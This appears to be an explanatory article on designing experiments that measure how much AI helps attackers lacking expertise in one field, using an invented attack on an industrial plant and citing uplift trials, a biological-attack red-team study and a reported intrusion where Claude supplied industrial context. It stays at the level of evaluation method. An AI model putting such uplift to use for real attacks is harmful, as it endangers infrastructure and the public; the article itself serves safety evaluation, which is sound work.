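# Stripped-team and knowledge-firewall exercises for measuring cross-domain AI uplift

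## What these exercises measure and how the two designs differ

Stripped-team and knowledge-firewall exercises are AI misuse experiments that measure how much AI helps a group with a harmful project that needs expertise in two fields when the group has expertise in only one. In a stripped-team exercise, the organisers leave experts in the second field out of the team. In a knowledge-firewall exercise, they include those experts but limit them to the information that an attacker from the first field would have. Both names are descriptive labels, and researchers who have run parts of such exercises have used other terms.

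Suppose a group of network specialists wants to disrupt an industrial plant. They can get into computer systems and move around inside them, but producing a particular effect in the plant also takes process engineering, the study of how a plant's equipment and materials behave, and none of them knows it. Organisers could test the group on a simulated plant and score its work out of 100. In this invented example, the specialists score 30 with the internet and technical manuals but no AI, and 55 when they have AI as well. A team that also includes process engineers scores 80 without AI. AI therefore adds 25 points to the specialists' score, which is half of the 50-point gap between the two teams without AI. This fraction is called gap closure.

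The divide between the two fields exists in real plants, where the computers and controllers that run physical equipment are called operational technology (OT). *Helping IT and OT Defenders Collaborate* (2019) describes cyber staff who typically do not understand the physical processes, and control-system operators who do not know the cyber side well. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the expertise OT demands has often deterred hackers, and that security experts now see AI lowering that barrier. In at least one real intrusion, at a Mexican water utility, the intruder showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, according to *AI in the Breach* by the industrial security company Dragos. Anthropic's model Claude supplied that context, and the attempt on the industrial side then failed. But an incident has no comparison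 group, so nobody knows how far the same intruder would have got without AI, which is the question an exercise is designed to answer.

### The basic terms

Uplift is how much access to AI improves a person's or team's performance when their other resources stay the same. The network specialists without AI therefore keep their search engine, manuals and software, which a real attacker would also have. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift in nearly the same way, as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already enable. It adds that reports of red teaming, in which people play the attacker to find a system's weaknesses, rarely include a baseline for measuring uplift.

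Other organisations use "uplift" more loosely, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes several competing uses. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term in relation to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI seldom uses it, and then to mean the change in performance from one model version to the next, which involves no human participants.

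Cross-domain uplift is uplift on the part of a project that requires expertise the team lacks, when another part requires expertise the team has. The specialists' 25 points count as cross-domain uplift only to the extent that they come from the process-engineering work. If AI only made the specialists faster at handling networks, their total would rise even though they knew no more about the plant than before.

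For this reason the organisers have to write out the harm chain, the sequence of steps that the project must complete, and mark each step with the field or fields it draws on. AISI ran into this difficulty with Cooling Tower, a simulated network focused on operational technology (OT), where it tests AI models working alone. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness at OT, because the model had got stuck in sections that involved ordinary IT. A single pass-or-fail result would not have shown which field stopped it. A newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

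Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people gain by practice and cannot fully put into words. An engineer with years in a control room may sense that a reading is wrong well before working out why. AI can pass on much of the process engineering that is written in textbooks. It is harder to guess whether AI can also substitute for tacit knowledge, and a test that requires only a written plan may not show whether it can.

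Leakage is the use, deliberate or not, of knowledge that participants are supposed to lack. An engineer who is pretending to lack that knowledge may steer colleagues away from a bad idea without noticing. Leakage can also affect a stripped team, for example if one of its network specialists once spent two summers working at a refinery.

The task on the simulated plant is a proxy task, a harmless task that requires the same skills as the harmful one. Each group in the comparison is called an arm, so stripped teams with AI are one arm and stripped teams without it are another. A full team has expertise in every field the task needs.

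### Why a team of experts in both fields can mislead

A team with experts in every relevant domain is poorly suited to measuring cross-domain uplift, because it has no gap in expertise for AI to fill. Standard advice on red teaming is to mix disciplines, which makes sense when the aim is to find as many flaws as possible. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), for example, recommends multi-functional teams in which technical staff look for weaknesses in the model while policy experts and ethicists look for other problems.

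Suppose the full team on the simulated plant scores 80 without AI and 84 with it. An organiser who tested only that team would report an uplift of 4 points and might conclude that the model is of little use to attackers, even though the network specialists gained 25 points from the same model.

Some evidence suggests that people who know less gain more from AI. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a randomised trial in which novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. The result was not statistically significant, and it compares skill levels within one field. It is also already dated, because in RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, newer AI agents solved every challenge in under an hour with little guidance, including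 some that both novices and fairly technical users had failed to solve with 2025 chatbots.

Other work suggests that expertise can increase how much a team gains from AI. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), which studied teams listing the possible effects of AI systems, concludes that AI "amplifies the expertise already in the room". If that held on the plant, the full team might gain more than the stripped one, and its uplift would overstate the single-field attacker's. The full team's uplift could therefore be too high or too low, and no standard correction converts it into a stripped team's.

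The full team can also spot AI errors that a single-field attacker would miss. If the model gives ten pieces of advice about the process and two are plausible but wrong, the engineers will reject those two. Network specialists working without engineers will act on all ten, and if one of the wrong ones affects an essential step, the whole attack chain fails. An organiser who watched only the full team would therefore overestimate how much the model helps the single-field attackers they are worried about.

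*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) distinguishes gains that come from adopting an answer the AI supplies from gains that also depend on the human, through checking for errors or knowing when to rely on the model. In an older dataset it re-examines, where advice went only from AI to human, people's gains came almost entirely from deferring to the AI when it was right. The full team can judge when to defer on process questions. The specialists have much less basis for that judgement, though they can look things up, question the model again or watch how the simulated plant responds. It is hard to tell from engineers' behaviour how far such checks make up for a lack of process knowledge.

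### The two designs side by side

Both designs try to put the missing field back to zero, and they go about it differently.

| | Stripped team | Knowledge firewall |
|---|---|---|
| Who works on the simulated plant | Network specialists only | Network specialists and process engineers, under restrictions |
| Why the team lacks process engineering | Nobody on it ever learned the subject | Rules and barriers keep the engineers from using what they know |
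| Likeness to the full team | Different people, who may differ in more than the missing field | The same kind of people |
| Main threat to the result | Other differences between the teams | Leakage |

A knowledge firewall depends on the exercise staff, who decide what information reaches participants. They might let an engineer act on a fact about the process only if the network specialists could have found it in public sources, or if the AI supplied it. The Nth Country Experiment, a US study of the 1960s, used this kind of restriction when it confined physicists to public information. An organisation that tests dangerous capabilities may already have suitable experts, which makes the design practical. Because the firewalled team and the full team come from the same pool, a difference between their scores is also easier to attribute to the missing knowledge.

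The engineers still have their expertise, and any that leaks into the exercise can bias the result in either direction. Leakage in the arm without AI raises the baseline and makes AI look less useful. Leakage in the arm with AI credits the model with an engineer's judgement, most obviously when the engineer quietly ignores bad advice. Tacit knowledge is the hardest to keep out, because staff can remove a manual but can't stop an engineer from sensing that something is wrong.

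Members of a stripped team are real non-specialists, not experts acting the part. When a network specialist accepts a wrong claim about the process, it is because they found it convincing, and an attacker with the same background might well accept it too. Participants still vary in knowledge distance, which is how far their own field lies from the missing one. An electrical engineer, for example, is closer to process engineering than a web developer is. The stripped team may also differ from the full team in ways unrelated to process engineering. The full team's process engineers might be older, more patient, or better at reading technical papers. Part of the 50-point gap would then come from those differences, and an organiser could not tell how much.

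### What researchers have run so far

No public study appears to have run either design in full on a dangerous two-field task. The evidence comes from partial cases, and the closest one shows how large those other differences between teams can be.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported a RAND exercise in which cells of three people played malicious actors and wrote attack plans on paper over seven weeks. The organisers suggested that each of the 12 main cells include a strategist, someone with experience of biology and someone with experience of language models, so these were close to full teams. For each of four scenarios, one cell had only the internet, and two others each also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Experts in biology and in security scored each plan from 1 to 9 for feasibility in their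 own field. The combined score was the geometric mean of the two, which is lower than an ordinary average when the scores are uneven. For example, a 9 and a 1 give 3 instead of 5. Plans from the cells with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that chance could easily explain.

One of those cells shows how weakness in one field can undermine a harm chain. It scored 4.50 for operations, compared with 3.00 for the internet-only cell on the same scenario, but only 1.25 for biology. Its operational work relied on biological claims that were confused or wrong. Its combined score was 2.37.

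Three extra cells, all on that scenario and all with AI, were closer to stripped teams. Two of these, the "crimson" cells, had operational experience but no substantial background in biology or language models. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, while the main cells with the same two models scored 2.37 and 3.24. The lack of expertise seems to have lowered their scores even with AI. But there was no crimson cell without AI, so the study cannot show how much, if at all, the models helped these people. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, and filling such knowledge gaps was not their main subject.

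The "black" cell's result is odder. Its members were highly experienced with language models but had no background in biology or operations, yet their plan scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. Four judges scored it instead of eight, and it skipped the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. With the same deduction, it would lose first place but still lead its scenario comfortably. Mouton and colleagues attributed the biological part of its success to diligent reading of the academic literature, not to the model. They concluded that the make-up of a team appeared to matter more than access to AI, and Walsh (2024), in a critique of the study, singled out the same lesson. This is awkward for stripped-team exercises because three good readers who lacked the relevant background outscored teams that were supposed to have it, and an organiser with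 only one or two teams in each arm could easily mistake their talent for uplift.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), a harmless experiment, came closer to the right comparison. It randomly split eight Anthropic researchers, none of them robotics experts, into a team with Claude and a team without, and both tried to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team with Claude got more done and took about half the time. Because both teams lacked the same expertise, the difference between them bears directly on what AI adds for people without it. But there was only one team in each arm, and no team of roboticists to show how far the non-experts were from expert performance without AI.

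Before the experiment, the organisers checked whether Claude Opus 4.1, then the current model, could do the tasks by itself. It could not. Ilie, Freeman and Troy recall that it got stuck connecting to the robot, much as the team without Claude did. Newer models may well not get stuck. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports a test by the consultancy Booz Allen in an isolated OT laboratory, where AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. Such tests involve no stripped team and measure no uplift, but they affect how to interpret exercises that do. Vaccaro and colleagues want every uplift study to include an arm in which AI works alone, partly to catch cases where the human only relays the model's output. If AI alone scored 55 on the simulated plant, the network specialists' 55 would no longer be evidence about network specialists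 in particular, since a group with expertise in neither field might have done just as well.

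## Choosing the missing field, the comparison groups and the measure

Before recruiting anyone, organisers have to decide which field to leave out, which harmless task to use, which groups to compare and how to turn the scores into a result. Careful work later will not make up for bad choices at this stage. Two workplace trials, at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and Procter & Gamble, help to show why. Both had hundreds of participants and tested whether AI could stand in for expertise they lacked, though neither trial was about misuse.

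### From the harm chain to the missing field

The organisers start by writing out the harm chain. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) divided each kind of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attack into seven or eight steps. They made the first three decisions for their participants, including the choice of target, and asked them to plan the rest. The plans were easier to compare because everyone worked on the same problem. Organisers with a simulated plant could likewise tell every team what effect to aim for.

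Next, they mark each step with the field it needs. In the plant example, getting in takes network skills, deciding what to change takes process engineering, and making the change takes both.

They then ask which missing field would stop the project. Suppose the network specialists have an 80% chance of completing the network steps and a 10% chance of completing the process steps. Both have to succeed, so the whole project has an 8% chance. If AI raises the chance of completing the network steps to 90%, the total rises only to 9%, but if it raises the chance of completing the process steps to 40%, the total rises to 32%. Process engineering is therefore the field to leave out. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies probabilities in the same way to model cyberattacks, and identifies the phases where uplift has the largest effect on the total as bottlenecks.

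In cybersecurity, organisers can look for bottlenecks in records of real attacks. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind starts from a set of representative attack chains and uses data on real intrusions from the security company Mandiant to look for the stages that hold attackers back. There are probably far fewer records of projects that need two distant fields, so organisers will depend more on asking specialists where outsiders get stuck.

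A step that everybody fails is a poor choice, even though it is a bottleneck. If process engineers fail at it as often as network specialists do, leaving the engineers out creates no gap for AI to close. The choice also depends on the attacker, so for a group of disgruntled plant engineers, the missing field would be network intrusion. An organisation worried about both network specialists and plant engineers would need two exercises, because AI may be much better at supplying one field than the other.

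Multiplying probabilities works well enough for choosing a field, but it is a weak basis for the final score. One shortcut is to test a single step and assume that the earlier ones succeeded, as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) does with one step of a six-step cyber scenario. An exercise could do the same by giving every team a working connection to the plant. This saves time but hides mistakes that teams carry from one step to the next. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) treats each step as either a success or a failure, and acknowledges that this is a strong assumption. In practice, teams often get a step only partly right, and the error may not matter until later.

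The two approaches can also give very different results. For one type of attack in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiplying the success rates of the phases gives an overall rate of 0.084, while test evidence on AI models gives 0.60. The paper leaves this sevenfold difference as an open question. At least some teams in an exercise should therefore attempt the whole chain.

### Finding a harmless task that resembles the real one

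Organisers need a way to check that the proxy task requires the same skills as the harmful one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing each task by a list of numbers. Their example uses 18, covering the thinking involved, the knowledge needed in six domains, the resources required and the risk. A similarity index then compares the two lists, giving more weight to the numbers that matter most. A second formula converts the index into a probability that the proxy is valid. In their biosecurity example, a similarity of 0.78 gives a probability of 88%.

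These figures are only illustrations, because Vaccaro and colleagues assumed the second formula's coefficients instead of estimating them from data. The index also needs correcting before use. As printed, it halves if the organisers double every weight, and a task compared with itself does not generally score 1. A weighted cosine similarity, a standard measure of whether two lists of numbers have the same proportions, avoids both problems.

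Even a repaired index can be high for a proxy that barely tests the missing field. A proxy for the plant attack might match on 17 of the 18 numbers but need almost no process engineering, which would make it useless here. Four of the numbers also describe risk, on which a harmless task should differ from the real one. For a cross-domain exercise, it makes sense to check the missing field separately and leave out the risk numbers.

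Even if a proxy looks similar to the harmful task on paper, nobody can run the harmful task to confirm that the results would match. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose testing whether results on a proxy predict results on similar but distinct tasks. The suggested threshold in the main text is that the proxy explains more than 25% of the variation in performance on those other tasks, but in the appendix it is a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to only about 6% of the variation. The stricter threshold seems better, because a proxy that explains 6% of the variation is almost useless as a guide.

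A small pilot can catch many bad proxies with less effort. The organisers give the task to a few process engineers and a few network specialists, all working without AI. If the engineers don't perform clearly better, the task is not testing process engineering, whatever its similarity score.

The scoring must also cover the missing field. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can raise scores through fluent or wordy text without any gain in capability. Gupta and colleagues used separate panels of technical and operational experts, without telling them which group had written each plan. Each panel graded every step on its own subject, and both estimated the chance that the whole plan would work. For the plant, a panel of process engineers could grade the process steps in the same way. A gain on those steps would be direct evidence that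 AI had supplied the missing expertise.

### The four arms

The complete design compares full and stripped teams, each with and without AI. In each label, the letter shows the type of team and the number shows whether it had AI. The scores are averages from the invented plant example.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Full team | F0 = 80 | F1 = 84 |
| Stripped team | S0 = 30 | S1 = 55 |

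Organisers should recruit the network specialists as one pool, then randomly assign them to a full or stripped team and to AI or no AI. The process engineers join the full teams afterwards. This limits unrelated differences between full and stripped teams that would distort the gap. All four arms need the same time, instructions and ordinary research tools.

Using each team twice, first without AI and then with it, saves money but can mix the effect of AI with that of extra working time. Gupta and colleagues had one group write plans on the first day and revise them with a model on the second. They called the improvement "revisionist uplift" and reported it separately from "generative uplift", the difference between people who had the model from the start and people who planned without it. Only generative uplift corresponds to S1 − S0, because no group in that study revised its plans without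 AI, and revisionist uplift therefore includes the benefit of a second day's work as well as that of AI.

No-AI arms are becoming harder to run. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, points out that search engines increasingly include AI and that participants can use commercial models after hours. *Cyborg evals* quotes a February 2026 update from the evaluation group METR, in which 30% to 50% of surveyed developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues also heard about shifting baselines in interviews with 16 practitioners for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026). If stripped teams in the no-AI arm quietly use AI, S0 rises and the model looks less helpful than it is.

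*Cyborg evals* proposes a different baseline, in which people with the newest AI compete against people with the previous generation. This is a workable fallback, and the older AI may be closer to what a real attacker would otherwise use. But the comparison measures only what the new model adds over the previous one, so several small improvements could add up to a large uplift that no single exercise had detected.

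Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an AI-alone arm, which would be the fifth. They divide the team's score with AI by either the team's score without AI or the AI's own score, whichever is higher. If AI alone scored 50 on the plant, the stripped team's result would be 55/50, or 1.1, so the people would be adding a little to what the AI does alone.

### Turning four scores into a result

Four quantities follow from the table of arms.

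| Measure | Formula | Plant example |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift of the stripped team | S1 − S0 | 55 − 30 = 25 |
| Gap without AI | F0 − S0 | 80 − 30 = 50 |
| Gap closure | (S1 − S0) / (F0 − S0) | 25 / 50 = 50% |
| Interaction | (S1 − S0) − (F1 − F0) | 25 − 4 = 21 |

Gap closure is 0% if AI adds nothing and 100% if the stripped team with AI matches the full team without it. It can exceed 100%. Because the formula does not include F1, a gap closure of 100% does not mean that the missing experts are no longer useful. A full team with AI might still do much better.

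Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio, S1/S0, which is about 1.8 on the plant. A ratio is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on the baseline. They give a ratio of 5 as an example of an effect large enough to cause concern. A team that starts at 30 out of 100 could not reach that even with a perfect score. A team that went from 1 to 5 would reach it and still be 75 points behind the full team. With a baseline of zero the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a sign that AI has made a new capability possible. Gap closure can still be calculated with a zero baseline, and would be 50% if S0 were 0, S1 were 40 and F0 were 80.

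Neither the ratio nor gap closure shows why the stripped team improved. AI helps almost any team to search, draft and organise its work, and some of the 25 points may come from that. The interaction subtracts the full team's 4-point gain, which is a rough estimate of this general help because that team already has process engineers. That leaves 21 points for filling the gap, or 42% of the 50-point difference.

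The subtraction assumes that general help is worth the same to both teams, which may be wrong. A full team already near the maximum score has little room to improve, so its gain understates the general help and the interaction comes out too high. If AI mainly amplifies expertise, the full team gains more and the interaction is negative, even though the stripped team may have become much more dangerous. A negative interaction should never be a reason to dismiss a large S1 − S0 in a safety decision.

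The choice of scale can change which team appears to benefit more from AI. Suppose AI raises a stripped team's success rate from 20% to 40% and a full team's from 80% to 95%. The stripped team gained 20 percentage points and the full team 15, so the interaction is +5 percentage points. But AI removed three quarters of the full team's failures and only a quarter of the stripped team's. Organisers should choose the scale before they see results. They will also need more teams to estimate the interaction than to estimate uplift, because the interaction combines the random variation of all four arms.

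Gap closure has a different weakness, which is that it becomes unstable when the gap is small. Let g be the gap closure and s the standard error of each arm's average, meaning how much that average would typically vary if the organisers repeated the exercise with new teams. If the arms are independent and equally precise, the standard error of gap closure is approximately:

(s / gap) × √(1 + g² + (1 − g)²)

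With s at 5 points, a gap of 50 points and a gap closure of 50%, this comes to about 12 percentage points. With the same gap closure but a gap of only 10 points, it rises to about 61 percentage points, which makes the result almost meaningless. The approximation fails for still smaller gaps, because chance can push the measured gap to zero or below. The organisers should therefore report uplift and the gap separately, each with its uncertainty, and set in advance a minimum gap below which they will not calculate gap closure.

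Some researchers would put less weight on such formulas. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues, after a trial run with volunteers, that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies and that a rich description of how AI changes people's behaviour is more useful. Description can help with the interaction. For example, a recording of network specialists asking AI about the process and then acting on the answer is evidence of gap-filling that doesn't depend on subtracting one arm's results from another's. But description cannot show how the same people would have done without AI, so it works better alongside the four arms than in place of them.

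### The Boston Consulting Group trial

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, tested whether consultants could do data science with ChatGPT. The trial ran in March and April 2024 and used GPT-4. About 480 consultants completed it, each attempting two of three 90-minute tasks. Half of those recruited were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT, while the others received training in conventional resources such as the programming website Stack Overflow. A separate group of 44 data scientists did the tasks without AI as a benchmark.

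According to an article by BCG, consultants without ChatGPT (S0) reached 29% of the data scientists' (F0) benchmark on the coding task, and consultants with it (S1) reached 86%. The uplift is 57 points and the gap is 71 points, so gap closure is 57/71, or about 80%.

However, the same article gives the gain as 49 percentage points, which does not match the difference between 29 and 86. The figures in the paper by Wiles and colleagues are consistent and give a slightly lower result.

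| Task | Points behind data scientists, without AI | Points behind, with ChatGPT | Gap closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 78% |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 62% |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 40% |

The coding task was to clean and combine two sets of sales data in Python. BCG notes that many consultants had cleaned data with other software, so they knew roughly what a correct result looked like. They could catch some of ChatGPT's mistakes, which network specialists might not be able to do with advice about a chemical process. The prediction task, which was to model football results, was more open-ended, and ChatGPT was more likely to mislead people. The score for this task also measured how close an answer came to one of the data scientists' answers, so a better but unusual model would have lost points.

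The choice of measure can matter a great deal, as the coding task in Wiles and colleagues' study shows. They had planned to count only fully correct final answers, but none of the 133 consultants who submitted the task without ChatGPT got one, and only five of the 167 with ChatGPT did, about 3%. They therefore switched to the share of ten steps that each person completed correctly, weighted by difficulty, which produced the 78% figure. A harm chain usually fails if any essential step fails, so an exercise that gave credit for each step could report a high gap closure for teams that almost never finish. More time might have let more of the consultants finish, but a misuse exercise should still report both the full-completion rate and the step score.

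After the tasks, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the consultants who had used it did no better than the others. During the tasks they had performed far above their own level without learning the field, so the uplift depended on continued access to the tool. They also became too confident in it. On questions that GPT-4 could not answer, they estimated its chance of success 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the control group did.

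The trial's data scientists never used AI, so the trial has no F1, which is needed to calculate the interaction. They were also volunteers from a different job, rather than consultants randomly assigned a data-science colleague. Each task needed only the missing field, so the trial did not test whether people can combine AI's knowledge of that field with their own expertise in another.

### The Procter & Gamble trial

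An experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble did have all four arms. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to develop ideas for products, packaging or marketing in their own business units, and randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from the commercial side and one from research and development (R&D), so the pairs correspond to full teams and the individuals to stripped ones. The trial ran from May to July 2024. The AI tool was built on GPT-4, except in the July workshop, which used the newer GPT-4o.

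The later journal version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* covers 791 professionals. Evaluators who did not know which condition each proposal came from scored it from 1 to 10. Individuals without AI are the baseline (S0 = 0), and the unit is the standard deviation of their scores. Pairs without AI scored +0.245 (F0), individuals with AI +0.373 (S1) and pairs with AI +0.392 (F1).

Gap closure is therefore 0.373/0.245, or 152%. AI added 0.147 to the pairs, so the interaction is 0.373 − 0.147 = 0.226. *The Cybernetic Teammate* uses the same subtraction to suggest that about 40% of the individuals' gain was help that teams also receive, and that the other 60% came from AI replacing some of what a teammate provides. The paper describes this split as indicative only.

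The 152% figure does not show how much AI helped by supplying the missing expertise, although taken literally it would mean that AI more than replaced a colleague from the other field. The individuals lacked a colleague as well as that expertise. A second person of any background brings extra ideas, catches mistakes and shares the work, and AI may have been replacing any of that. Neither gap closure nor the interaction separates this kind of help from the missing expertise. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that pairs with similar expertise might have given different results, but they did not test any.

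Replacing the missing expert with someone who lacks that expertise keeps the full and stripped teams the same size. Procter & Gamble could have paired commercial staff with other commercial staff. In the plant example, someone without process engineering skills would replace each engineer. If the replacement is another network specialist, the stripped team has more network skill than the full team. A replacement from neither field avoids this but may contribute less than anyone a real attacker would recruit. Organisers have to decide which distortion is smaller for the attacker they have in mind.

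The trial is also a real example of an unstable ratio. The 0.245 gap has a standard error of 0.120, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.48. Even if the uplift were known exactly, gap closure could be anywhere from 78% to several thousand percent. Among staff who rarely worked on new products, pairs without AI beat individuals by only 0.023, while individuals with AI gained 0.324, a gap closure of about 1,400%. Adjusting for participants' characteristics, as well as business unit and date, changed the gap to −0.132 and gap closure to −273%, though the uplift changed little, from 0.324 to 0.360.

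The same evaluators also rated how technical the proposals were, from 1 to 7, and these ratings give cleaner evidence. Among individuals without AI, R&D staff tended to make technical proposals and commercial staff market-oriented ones. With AI, this difference largely disappeared. Team size cannot explain the change, because everyone in this comparison worked alone. The result suggests that AI helped both groups go beyond their own fields.

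Still, a proposal can be technical without being technically sound. The evaluators also rated feasibility and found no significant differences between the arms, although AI improved novelty and expected impact. Feasibility matters most in a misuse exercise, and an overall quality score could rise without the plan becoming any more likely to work.

Both trials are also more than two years old, and AI has improved a lot since. The BCG trial used tasks that ChatGPT could not solve by itself, which made sense for studying how people work with AI. Current agents could probably complete all three tasks. Organisers of a misuse exercise should not select tasks that today's models fail, because attackers have no reason to choose their projects that way and the measured uplift would be too low.

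## Assembling a team that lacks one field

Once the organisers have chosen the missing field, they have to screen out people who know it and match the remaining candidates to the full team in other respects. Neither step is ever perfect, because people pick up bits of other fields at school and at work, and teams differ in ways that nobody thought to measure.

### Screening for the missing field

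The simplest screen is a questionnaire about education and work history. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) relied on self-reported backgrounds to recruit 57 biology novices, who worked on difficult problems with or without AI. Most of the ten who answered the written questions had studied subjects such as English, film and psychology. But one had a degree in sociology and kinesiology, the study of human movement, and another was taking a master's in psychology with a concentration in neuroscience, so both had probably studied more biology than the film graduate.

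Without AI, the group averaged about 5% on a test of virology troubleshooting and experts averaged 22%, which suggests that the screen worked well enough. How the stripped teams without AI score on the simulated plant can provide the same kind of check, but only after it is too late to replace anyone.

A degree is also a poor guide to practical experience. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people in a real laboratory. The trial admitted only applicants with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in certain laboratory techniques, yet half of those recruited came from biological fields. This was reasonable for a study of laboratory skill, because someone can study biology for years and do very little laboratory work. But in an exercise where the team had to lack biology as a whole,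 half of these novices would already have known part of the field.

Hong and colleagues also measured biology experience with a 30-point survey, on which 84% of participants scored 10 or less. They collected the baseline surveys in the fifth session, after laboratory work had begun. That timing is fine for describing a group, but organisers who want to use the answers to exclude people need them before assigning anyone to an arm.

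For the simulated plant, the questionnaire should cover both coursework and time on industrial sites. Specific questions work better than general ones, because someone who says they know no process engineering may still answer yes when asked whether they have ever worked at a site with a control room.

A short test can identify people who know the excluded field even though their background doesn't show it. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) used 15 multiple-choice questions to sort 179 students, mostly engineers, who were about to spend three days studying how language models work. Students who answered at least eight correctly were classed as advanced. They had all rated their own knowledge beforehand, and for language models those ratings had a correlation of 0.6 with measured performance. Self-ratings therefore explained only about 36% of the variation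 in performance, which is a good reason to test people as well as ask them.

Fifteen questions are still too few to place people precisely. Suppose each question has four options, and an applicant knows five answers and guesses the other ten. The chance of getting at least eight right is about 47%, so whether this person counts as a novice depends on luck. A longer test would help, and so would a short interview with anyone near the cut-off.

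Applicants who want a paid place also have a reason to hide what they know. Anand and Idan did not tell students how they would use the scores, and exercise organisers can do the same. A score far below chance is a warning sign that an applicant is deliberately answering wrongly.

The screening test must not teach people the subject. In the same experiment, some of the beginners using ChatGPT received a roadmap of the essential topics in a recommended order. They averaged 0.45 out of 1 on the final exam, compared with 0.38 for those who used ChatGPT without it. The difference was only weakly significant, but a carelessly written screening test or briefing pack could help network specialists in much the same way. The test questions should come from parts of process engineering that the plant task doesn't use.

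### Adjacent training

A network specialist will remember some school chemistry and may have read about a famous industrial accident. A real attacker with the same background would too, so the standard should be what network specialists usually know about process engineering, rather than no knowledge at all. The organisers could give the test to a few dozen network specialists who will not take part, then exclude applicants who score well above that group.

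People from neighbouring jobs are harder to classify. Some network specialists have never run an industrial process but have spent years securing industrial sites, where they have heard engineers argue about alarms and shutdowns. Whether they belong on the stripped team depends on which attackers the organisers are worried about. They know too much to represent ordinary criminal hackers, but leaving them out would make the team too weak to represent a group that could recruit from the industrial security business.

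This choice would matter less if AI helped all outsiders equally. The best direct test of that comes from a trading company.

### The IG Group experiment

Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, studied 78 employees of the British financial technology company IG Group. Each had to outline and then write an article for the company's website, a job its web analysts normally do. According to Ben Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, the group included 12 web analysts, 26 marketing specialists and 40 technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists. The marketing specialists did related work but had not written such articles, while the technology specialists had no background in marketing or writing.

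The researchers gave a randomly chosen group of these people an AI tool built for IG. According to Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026), IG executives then graded the work from 1 to 5. The average scores were as follows.

| Group | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
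| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

On the outline, AI more than closed the gap for both groups of outsiders. The marketing specialists gained 1.14 against a gap of 0.78, closing 146% of it, and the technology specialists gained 1.03 against a gap of 0.80, closing 129%. The web analysts, who were the insiders, gained 0.30 from AI. Subtracting that leaves 0.84 for the marketing specialists and 0.73 for the technology specialists, so most of the outsiders' gain went beyond the general help that insiders also received. The experiment compared individuals with individuals, so it avoids the difference in team size that complicates the Procter & Gamble result.

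When writing the article with AI, however, the marketing specialists almost matched the web analysts, while the technology specialists stayed about half a point behind. AI seems not to have improved the technology specialists' writing. Harvard Business Review puts their scores at 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without, but Ben Rand gives 3.42 as the score with AI. One of the two sources has probably swapped the figures, but the difference is only 0.04 either way.

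Interviews suggest why. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports that technology specialists often made the AI's drafts worse by cutting promotional language they saw as spin, making articles too short for search engines and deleting the lines that invite readers to act. One data scientist, unsure what the AI's suggestions were for, "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing'". The marketing specialists had not written an article, but they knew what a good one looked like and could improve the draft. Bojinov, who worked on the experiment, describes the technology specialists as highly capable with AI tools, so poor AI skill is an unlikely explanation.

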